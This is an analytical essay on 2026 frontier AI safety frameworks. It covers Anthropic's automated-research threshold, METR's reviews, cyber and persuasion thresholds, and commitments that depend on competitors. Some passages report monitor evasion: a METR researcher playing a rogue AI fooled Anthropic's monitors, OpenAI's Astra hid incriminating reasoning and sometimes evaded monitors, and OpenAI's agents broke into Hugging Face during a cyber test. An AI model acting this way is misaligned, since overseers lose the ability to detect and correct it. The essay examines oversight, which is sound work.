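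Doubling the rate of progress takes more than doubling the yearly gain, because gains multiply. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled when a single year brings roughly that much. A year with an 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times as fast as normal (log 18 ÷ log 9).

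Each part of the definition combines something Anthropic can measure with something it has to choose.

| Part of the definition | What Anthropic can measure | What it has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Models could replace all research staff | Computing bills, salaries, success on sample tasks | The factor of five, and which tasks represent the whole job |
| Progress doubles | Growth in benchmark scores | The factor of two, the benchmarks and the baseline |
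| Automation plausibly explains much of it | Growth in staff and computing power | How likely "plausibly" is and how much is "substantial" |
| More acceleration seems likely | Past trends | How far to trust a forecast |

Whether the pace of progress has doubled depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. Suppose scores on some index rose by 10 points a year until 2024, by 15 in 2025 and by 28 now. The current pace is 2.8 times the pace before 2025 but less than 1.9 times the 2025 pace. If AI was already contributing significantly in 2025, that year can't serve as the baseline and the pace has more than doubled; otherwise it hasn't doubled. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic was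 fairly confident in August that the 2025 speed-up had come from factors other than AI.

Anthropic has also revised the definition twice. In February 2026, it referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, which readers could take to mean either twice the progress or twice each researcher's productivity. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that it meant progress.

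The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose other sources of progress decline, so that the yearly gain without AI would fall from ninefold to threefold, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, yet nobody would observe any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, since the two trends might keep offsetting each other. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revision took effect a week before 15 July, the date that Anthropic's next risk report covered. But it probably did not change the report's verdict, because overall progress was speeding up at the time. Anthropic also explained its reasons more fully than it had for the weapons threshold.

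### What staff surveys can establish

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower threshold, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model reached it, the company had to identify the main risks from models pursuing goals their makers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It acknowledged, as it had for Opus 4.5, that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder, and added that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

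The assessments became more subjective partly because the tests had become too easy. Once a model scores near the maximum, the test can no longer show whether the model is slightly or much better than its predecessor. Anthropic therefore relied more on asking its staff whether the model could do a junior researcher's job and how much more productive it made them. For Opus 4.5, the median gain reported by frequent users was about twofold, and the mean was over threefold. A few very high estimates can produce such a gap. If nine people report a twofold gain and a tenth reports a 15-fold gain, the median is two and the mean is 3.3.

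METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined this evidence for Anthropic's first risk report, which covered Opus 4.6 and earlier models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) treated the staff survey as little evidence that the risk was very low. In the updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and found that one respondent had never directly given the answer Anthropic reported.

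People also tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work, as METR found in an earlier study of programmers. A larger survey would not correct this, because if everyone overstates the gain by half, 500 answers give a more precise estimate than 20 do, but it is still too high. Frequent users may also be unrepresentative, because people who find a tool useful use it more.

Even an accurate answer about productivity would not show whether progress had doubled. In the autumn of 2026, METR asked Anthropic employees about the company's most capable internal model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on average, they said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The same investigation estimated that progress was only 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because AI may speed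 up only part of the work. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12)).

Surveys are still useful for finding where a model fails. For example, a researcher may notice that the model writes good code but chooses poor experiments. Surveys would be better evidence for a threshold decision if someone outside the company chose the respondents and questions in advance, collected the answers anonymously and compared some of the answers with timed work.

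Anthropic responded sensibly to its own doubts in February. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, which reduced the harm that a wrong judgement about the threshold could do.

### Claude's estimate of its own share

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The critic Nathan Calvin soon cited the figure in a public exchange with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of his reasons for doubting what the company stands for, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

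Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might give too much credit to other copies of itself or misjudge who had the idea behind a piece of work. The February figure offers some reassurance about the first problem, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude with 5% of human-led work would have reported a share of about 5% even if Claude had led nothing. If Anthropic used the same rater and criteria in both months, overcrediting at that rate can't explain much of the rise. But the work changed in those six months, and mistakes may be more common when people and AI systems work closely together.

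The figure also doesn't measure how important the work was. Claude could lead 26 of 100 tasks while people made every decision that determined how good the next model would be. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which could be true even if AI led a high share of tasks.

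Anthropic could test the index at little cost by having outside researchers rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings. If they agreed with the model on 95 of 100 items in February but only 75 in August, readers would know how much of the trend to discount.

### From "less than two" to "met"

Anthropic's verdicts changed quickly in the second half of 2026. The table lists them in order. Its sources are Anthropic's policy page, Zinner and, for Opus 5.5, thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

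| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic assessed | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Opus 4.6, against the entry-level threshold | Not crossed, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| August | Its models as of 15 July | Acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 2 November | Its current models | None past the threshold, though it "may imminently meet" it |
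| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress | Met |

Anthropic's August verdict was less clear than it looked. The company told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR had read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

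The public wording was true, but it hid how close the estimate was to the threshold. "Less than two" describes 1.1 as well as 1.97. A reader who saw 1.97 would want to know how large the error might be, which indicators Anthropic had used and what it would do if the next measurement was 2.05. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

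METR also measured the acceleration, studying internal data and interviewing employees from mid-August to late October. Scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

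Read as a rough probability distribution, that interval implies about a 40% chance that the pace had at least doubled. Under the cost formula, anyone who thinks a missed danger is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm should then act as though it had. If the test is instead whether a doubling is more likely than not, the answer is the opposite. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which standard to use here, just as it doesn't for weapons.

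The estimate also depends on which models are included. According to thezvi, adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so an outsider with access only to released models would have found less acceleration. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read her colleagues' findings and the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, so even people with the same documents disagreed.

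Anthropic wrote on 10 November, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It said it based its own determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is allowed under the policy, which covers a doubling that the company expects. The provision is sensible because a doubling takes time to confirm. If confirming a doubled pace takes six months of results, and that pace means an 81-fold gain a year, models will have made a ninefold gain before anyone is sure.

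But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not state in the filing which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. Zinner points out that METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company's caution was necessary.

### What follows from the verdict

Anthropic does not promise to stop development when it meets this threshold. It plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' goals and behaviour systematically, and search for jailbreaks more effectively than its public bug-bounty programme does. It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI systems examine the logs for threats, including those from employees and the AI systems themselves.

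Existing monitoring still needs improvement. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also had access to the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR inferred that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

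At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he described this as proactive and not a response to any incident. The delay was a real sacrifice in an industry where leading American companies are often only months apart. But the policy did not require it, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders were willing to do than of what the threshold obliges them to do.

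### Who makes the determination

Staff experts assess the risks and draft the risk report, and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (currently McCandlish) then make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews, and it now also approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. If Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar risks, both the trust and the board must approve the report. The policy does not let the trust overrule a verdict on a threshold.

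External reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly unredacted report and comment publicly on its evidence, reasoning and redactions. But review of heavily redacted reports is compulsory only if Anthropic itself decides that a model has passed this threshold. If it wrongly concludes that no model has, it avoids the review that might reveal the mistake.

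The November determination concerned future models and the overall pace, while Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold. Read literally, the compulsory review might therefore not apply to a report on Mythos 5.2. This gap may not matter in practice this time, because Anthropic's plans for this threshold include outside review and it brought in METR before it had to. Requiring a review whenever the company, the trust or an outside evaluator thinks a crossing is plausible would easily close the gap.

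The terms of a review matter as much as whether it takes place. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the investigation of research speed, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether this affected METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

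McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This is a stronger argument than ordinary trade secrecy, but Anthropic also benefits commercially from the redactions. A government agency or a second evaluator could examine the unredacted evidence without giving it to competitors. METR's findings also depend on data that Anthropic supplied, so a second evaluator would add more if it could choose which records to see.

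### Fixed rules and flexible judgement

Anthropic bars its external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, but its chief executive and another co-founder decide whether a threshold has been crossed. If declaring a danger would make the company lose money or fall behind competitors, they have a motive to find the evidence insufficient. Even an honest person who hopes for a particular answer may ask for another test only when the news is bad.

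Anthropic's interests partly conflict. Investors might welcome the claim that AI has greatly accelerated a company's research, but a company selling shares also has legal reasons to warn them of serious risks. Anthropic declared the threshold met days before its expected listing, so the declaration could be read as either salesmanship or candour, and no one can tell which reading is right without the forecasts.

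Anthropic argues for using judgement because it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. Earlier versions of the policy listed controls for future models, which Anthropic found too rigid. It now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument for safety. The case of offsetting trends supports this view, because someone writing a formula in February might not have thought of it. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

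Anthropic's policy contains some checks on this discretion. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted final report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company cannot use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. These checks make outright concealment difficult but are less effective against shared optimism, since employees also have reasons to want the company to succeed.

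Anthropic could keep much of the judgement flexible if it named beforehand the index, the baseline years and the models it will include, and stated how probable a doubling must be before it acts. Wilholt's shared conventions, or a common threshold of the kind Anterola and colleagues propose, would also prevent companies across the industry from choosing the baseline that suited them.

Forecasts need a different check, and Anthropic could provide one by depositing dated predictions with METR or a government institute, for example that its benchmark index will rise by a certain amount by the following June. It could allow publication once the figures no longer help competitors. Comparing a series of these predictions with the results would show whether the company tends to expect too much or too little. In the same announcement as the delay, Amodei called for laws that would give independent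 evaluators access similar to employees' and let regulators block training or deployment when they judge the risk unacceptable. Anthropic's executives would still supply much of the evidence under such laws, but regulators could overrule their judgment.

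## Which harms get a threshold: cyber attacks and persuasion

Anthropic has revised its thresholds for weapons and automated research several times, but it has no threshold for cyber attacks. OpenAI has two for cyber attacks and none for persuasion, while Google has one for each. The three companies build similar models, so these differences come mostly from decisions about which harms deserve a threshold. If a company sets no threshold for a harm, its framework requires no tests or safeguards for it, whatever the model can do.

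### What each company tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was still using the framework's definitions in September 2026. Google DeepMind follows version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in April 2026. The table's entries for Anthropic draw on the policy versions discussed earlier and on a comparison of cyber thresholds by Anterola and colleagues.

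| Harm or ability | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | One threshold, plus a lower level for less severe harm | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study, no threshold | Same as for chemical and biological weapons | No threshold since February 2026 |
| Cyber attacks | Two thresholds | One threshold | None |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | One threshold |
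| Persuasion or manipulation | None since April 2025 | One "exploratory" threshold | None |
| Evading human control | Under study, no threshold | A lower level for stealth and awareness of its situation | Covered in risk reports |

Nuclear weapons show how much the decision to set a threshold depends on the developer's choice. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, and that builders also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It therefore made them a "research category", meaning it studies the danger and works on tests but sets no threshold. Google faces the same secrecy and physical barriers, but covers nuclear weapons with the threshold it uses for biological ones.

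### Abilities and consequences in cyber thresholds

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating finding and exploiting useful security flaws. It reaches Critical, a much higher threshold, if it can, without human intervention, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

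The difference between the levels reflects a judgement about novelty. OpenAI uses High for abilities that significantly increase an existing risk, and Critical for ones that could create a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. At the Critical level, it fears that a single actor could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Google instead defines its threshold by consequences. A model reaches it if its help with high-impact cyber attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

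One model can therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google's, as Anterola and colleagues note. Suppose a model can attack ordinary company networks on its own, and criminals use it for 1,000 extra attacks a year, each of which costs the victim $5 million if it succeeds. If defenders stop 90% of the attacks, the added harm is $500 million a year. If they stop only half, it is $2.5 billion. The model meets OpenAI's definition in both cases. Whether it meets Google's depends on how many attacks defenders stop and on how much harm counts as "severe", which Google does not quantify.

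A model could also add a great deal of expected harm without automating an attack or making attacks easier to repeat on a large scale, for example by helping skilled attackers with one difficult step in disabling a power grid.

OpenAI's wording settles much of the value judgement in advance, so testers only have to find out what the model can do. But a model may then need expensive safeguards even if attackers could do little damage with it. Google's wording is closer to what people care about, but it leaves more to decide during the assessment, when the company is already preparing a release. Assessors have to estimate how many people will attack and how well others will defend themselves, which gives an assessor who hopes for a particular answer more room to reach it.

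Anthropic has tried neither approach. In version 2.2 of its policy, it acknowledged that models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" could pose serious risks, but said that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category from version 3.0 in February 2026 without settling either question. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but Anterola and colleagues point out that its policy does not commit it to any safeguards in response.

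A threshold that nobody has managed to define might reassure people without protecting them, which is a reason to drop it. But the need for a threshold was growing. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model on which Anterola and colleagues based their estimates of cyber harm.

Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos 5 to vetted partners despite the missing threshold. Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google initially limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners because of what the model could do. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* adds that Google could not rule out in its safety assessment that the model had reached various thresholds.

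Companies with three different policies thus restricted access to their most capable models in similar ways. A formal threshold matters more when a company wants to lift the restrictions. Without one, Anthropic can widen access to a model whenever it likes, and outsiders have no published standard to cite if they object.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's 2026 releases are the fullest record of a developer applying its own cyber thresholds. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at that level.

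On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model was used as an agent.

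Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company restarted that run on 28 August, designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

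The evidence for the designation was strong but did not match the definition exactly. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra also found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and it combined flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

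The definition requires zero-days of every severity in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's published examples come from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI also described Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than the definition's "without human intervention".

A developer that wanted to avoid the designation could have used these gaps to argue that Astra had not met it. OpenAI deserves some credit for resolving the doubt more cautiously, although customers also learn from a Critical rating how capable the product is.

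### What the designation required

For cybersecurity, as for biology, OpenAI's framework calls for further development to halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August, however, the company responded by stopping only some training and continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

OpenAI could defend this by saying it had not yet found Astra to be over the threshold, only that it couldn't rule this out. But by the time it made the finding, it had also decided that its safeguards were adequate, so the halt no longer applied. A developer that controls the date of the formal finding can therefore avoid a full halt without breaking its policy. The framework closes part of this gap by requiring extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but it does not require the company to stop development while it puts them in place.

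It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. Earlier in the summer, during a cyber test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the two-week pause followed this incident and gave it time to secure its training infrastructure. Astra was not involved in the break-in. A company without a Critical threshold might have paused for the same reason.

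OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, it was still promising an update and acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". On 1 September, it repeated the Critical definition from 2025. It had described Astra's safeguards in some detail, but it still judged them by the general requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

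That phrase leaves the main value judgement open, because OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how many successful attempts to get round its cyber safeguards are acceptable. On OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one past the model's refusals. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, which may stop many of the attempts that the model doesn't refuse.

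Some evidence about the other safeguards was less favourable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its visible reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehaviour. Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because other tests found it much better at respecting safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether better behaviour makes up for weaker monitoring depends on how much one trusts the behavioural tests, and the framework has no rule for weighing the two.

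The safeguards can also inconvenience users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might misclassify legitimate work as an attack, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT might then have to review an action before it continued, while tasks sent through the API would stop. A small group of testers got Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first, and more defenders were to get access later.

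In November, OpenAI released a second model at the Critical level, this time one built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers could use it at first. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, including 588 that were previously unknown. The company had reported 304 critical findings to the kernel's maintainers, along with proposed fixes.

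OpenAI could therefore put both models on the market under its Critical threshold, which required safeguards that the company considered sufficient. It made different choices about access for each product. This may be the right way to treat an ability that is as useful for repairing software as for attacking it. But people who hear that a company has a "Critical" threshold may wrongly expect the company to withhold a model that crosses it.

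### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google

Until April 2025, OpenAI also tracked persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's old rules did not allow it to release any model above medium, so further progress in persuasion could have blocked a release.

OpenAI abandoned that rule in the same update. It can now release a model that reaches High in a tracked category if the model has adequate safeguards. Keeping persuasion on the list would therefore not have prevented releases, but at some point it would have required OpenAI to build safeguards and show that they worked.

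OpenAI says it removed persuasion mainly because the risks do not fit its new criteria and many of them require solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It handles them by banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigating influence operations and supporting laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. According to Fortune, experts disagreed about the update as a whole, with some praising its clearer risk categories. thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key areas of risk.

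The need for solutions at the level of society is a weak reason to have no threshold. Pandemics also require such solutions, and OpenAI promises to contribute to pandemic preparedness as part of its response to a Critical biological model. Its framework still sets a threshold for biology.

The argument from the criteria depends on how OpenAI defines severe harm. Suppose a small group used a model to swing a national election. If nobody died and economists couldn't agree on the damage, the result would not be severe under a definition that counts only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. But many people would consider it worse than an expensive cyber attack. It could also be hard to reverse, because the winners would hold power for years and could change the rules for the next election.

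OpenAI could also have put persuasion on its list of research categories, which is for abilities that do not meet its criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. That list includes nuclear weapons and several ways a model might escape control. Leaving persuasion off both lists suggests that OpenAI saw it as a different and lesser kind of problem, not one that needed better tests before it could have a threshold.

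Google moved in the opposite direction five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches this threshold if people could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, and if severe additional harm could reasonably be expected to result. They say the threshold builds on Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new evaluations for this ability, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

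Version 3.1 still calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it "nascent". It does not specify how large a change in belief counts as "substantial". Google thus chose a less exact threshold over having none.

The two companies also draw different conclusions from the fact that manipulation tends to work slowly. Under OpenAI's criteria, a slow harm may get no threshold. Google keeps the threshold but recommends against security measures that would greatly hinder innovation, because it expects the harm to develop more slowly and thinks society can defend itself. Google's approach seems better. A slow harm leaves more time to respond, which is a good reason for lighter safeguards, but a developer can use that time only if it looks for the harm.

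OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in a document written for regulators. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on harmful manipulation, although its main safety framework still leaves persuasion out.

### A broader list of harms

Some researchers think that both companies' lists are too narrow. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) define intolerable risks to include inequality, economic loss, unwelcome changes in social values and severe harm to human rights, as well as threats to public safety. Their eight categories are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of human oversight, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption.

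They argue that focusing on the misuse of advanced and "at times futuristic" abilities draws attention away from the harm existing models do. In their view, this focus also leaves out gradual effects, such as large-scale discrimination or the decline of democratic norms, and so lets the industry avoid responsibility for them. Their own first draft, in November 2024, covered only abilities that malicious people could exploit. They widened it after workshops and comments from researchers, companies, civil society and governments.

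Discrimination is a useful test of OpenAI's criteria because it is often easy to measure. Suppose employers use a model to screen 10 million job applications from members of a minority, and the model lowers each applicant's chance of an interview by two percentage points. Together, the applicants lose 200,000 interviews. If one interview in ten leads to a job, 20,000 people miss out on work. Other applicants would get most of those jobs, so the total economic damage might be close to zero. A harm threshold defined in deaths and dollars would not capture the injustice, even with accurate measurements.

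A developer can reasonably decide not to set a capability threshold for discrimination. A model can discriminate without advanced capabilities, and whether it does depends heavily on how an employer uses it. Employment law and audits of hiring systems may therefore work better than safeguards at release. This reasoning holds only if the law covers the harm and somebody enforces it, so a developer who leaves a harm to others should be able to name them.

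Even a broader list omits some harms. Raman and colleagues leave environmental damage outside their scope, though they concede that nobody can dismiss it. A longer list also leaves less staff and money for each harm. If a company with 60 testers tracks three harms, it can assign 20 people to each, but with eight harms it can assign only seven or eight. Someone who thinks a pandemic is by far the worst possibility may prefer the shorter list, even if she agrees that discrimination and manipulation are serious.

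### Harms that are hard to measure

Measurability is the OpenAI criterion that looks least like a value judgement. It is useful because if no test can show whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer can announce whatever verdict it likes and outsiders cannot check it.

But measurability depends partly on what developers choose to study. A company that spends nothing on tests for manipulation will have no good ones, and can then cite their absence as a reason not to track manipulation. The company scientists similarly avoided finding a chemical's hormonal effects by not measuring them.

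OpenAI also applies the criterion loosely to some harms it does track. For example, a model reaches High in AI self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. That impact is not much easier to measure than a change of opinion.

A model's ability to persuade is fairly easy to test. Suppose 10,000 people join an experiment before a referendum. Half discuss the referendum with a model that argues for a yes vote, and half talk to the model about something unrelated. Afterwards, 54% of the first group support the proposal, compared with 50% of the second. The standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

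Using this result to estimate the harm is harder. If 10 million people vote and the yes side is behind by 100,000, it needs 50,000 voters to switch. At four switches per 100 conversations, the model would have to talk to 1.25 million people, or one voter in eight. If half of the effect wore off before polling day, it would have to talk to 2.5 million. If the other side used a similar model, their effects might largely cancel out. The experiment measures none of these things, although a developer could learn something about the number of conversations from its own records.

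This uncertainty is similar in kind to the uncertainty about biological attacks, yet developers set thresholds for biology because the possible harm is so large. Measurability alone therefore can't explain why one danger gets a threshold and the other does not. Much of the difference comes from the judgement that mass death is worse than mass manipulation. That judgement may well be correct, but it is moral and political, and no test can replace it.

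Difficulty measuring a harm is a legitimate reason to choose a different response, but not to treat the harm as zero. A developer can limit use of the ability, pay independent researchers to build tests, or adopt a provisional threshold and revise it as evidence comes in.

Somebody outside the company should be able to add a harm to the list and set a date for its first evaluation, so that the developer can't neglect tests it would rather not have. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds through deliberation among many groups, which is needed at least as much for choosing the harms as for choosing the numbers. A virologist can judge whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but her training gives her no special authority to decide whether a stolen election is worse than a thousand deaths.

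## Thresholds that depend on competitors and on benefits

Once a developer has chosen which harms to track, it still has to decide how much risk it may add when a competitor is less careful, or when a dangerous model is also very useful. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable. In February 2026, it replaced much of that promise with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI and Google also take competitors into account, and Anthropic and Google weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

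### From a promise to a plan

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". If it couldn't meet the required standard for a released model, even with temporary measures, it would replace the model with a weaker one. If it couldn't protect a model's weights from theft, it would delete them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

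A footnote allowed one exception to this promise. Anthropic might relax its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge how large the total risk was and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

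Since version 3, Anthropic has listed its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. It intends to carry out the plans whatever others do, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if others don't.

Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model (one past its threshold for automated AI research), it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it does at least as well as they do. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

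These commitments don't require Anthropic to delay in what may be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. If each of four competitors has an 80% chance of satisfying Anthropic, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 41%. When Anthropic is ahead, the required delay lasts no longer than its lead, however dangerous the model. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances, but its leaders would decide whether to do so.

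### Why Anthropic doesn't want to stop alone

Anthropic argues that safety is a collective-action problem, in which each company may do what seems sensible on its own and all of them end up worse off. The total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

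In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic explains why its earlier strategy ran into trouble. It had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the tests left it unsure whether its models had crossed, which weakened the public case for action, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also expected to need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. It cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible" and says achieving it will probably require help from national security agencies.

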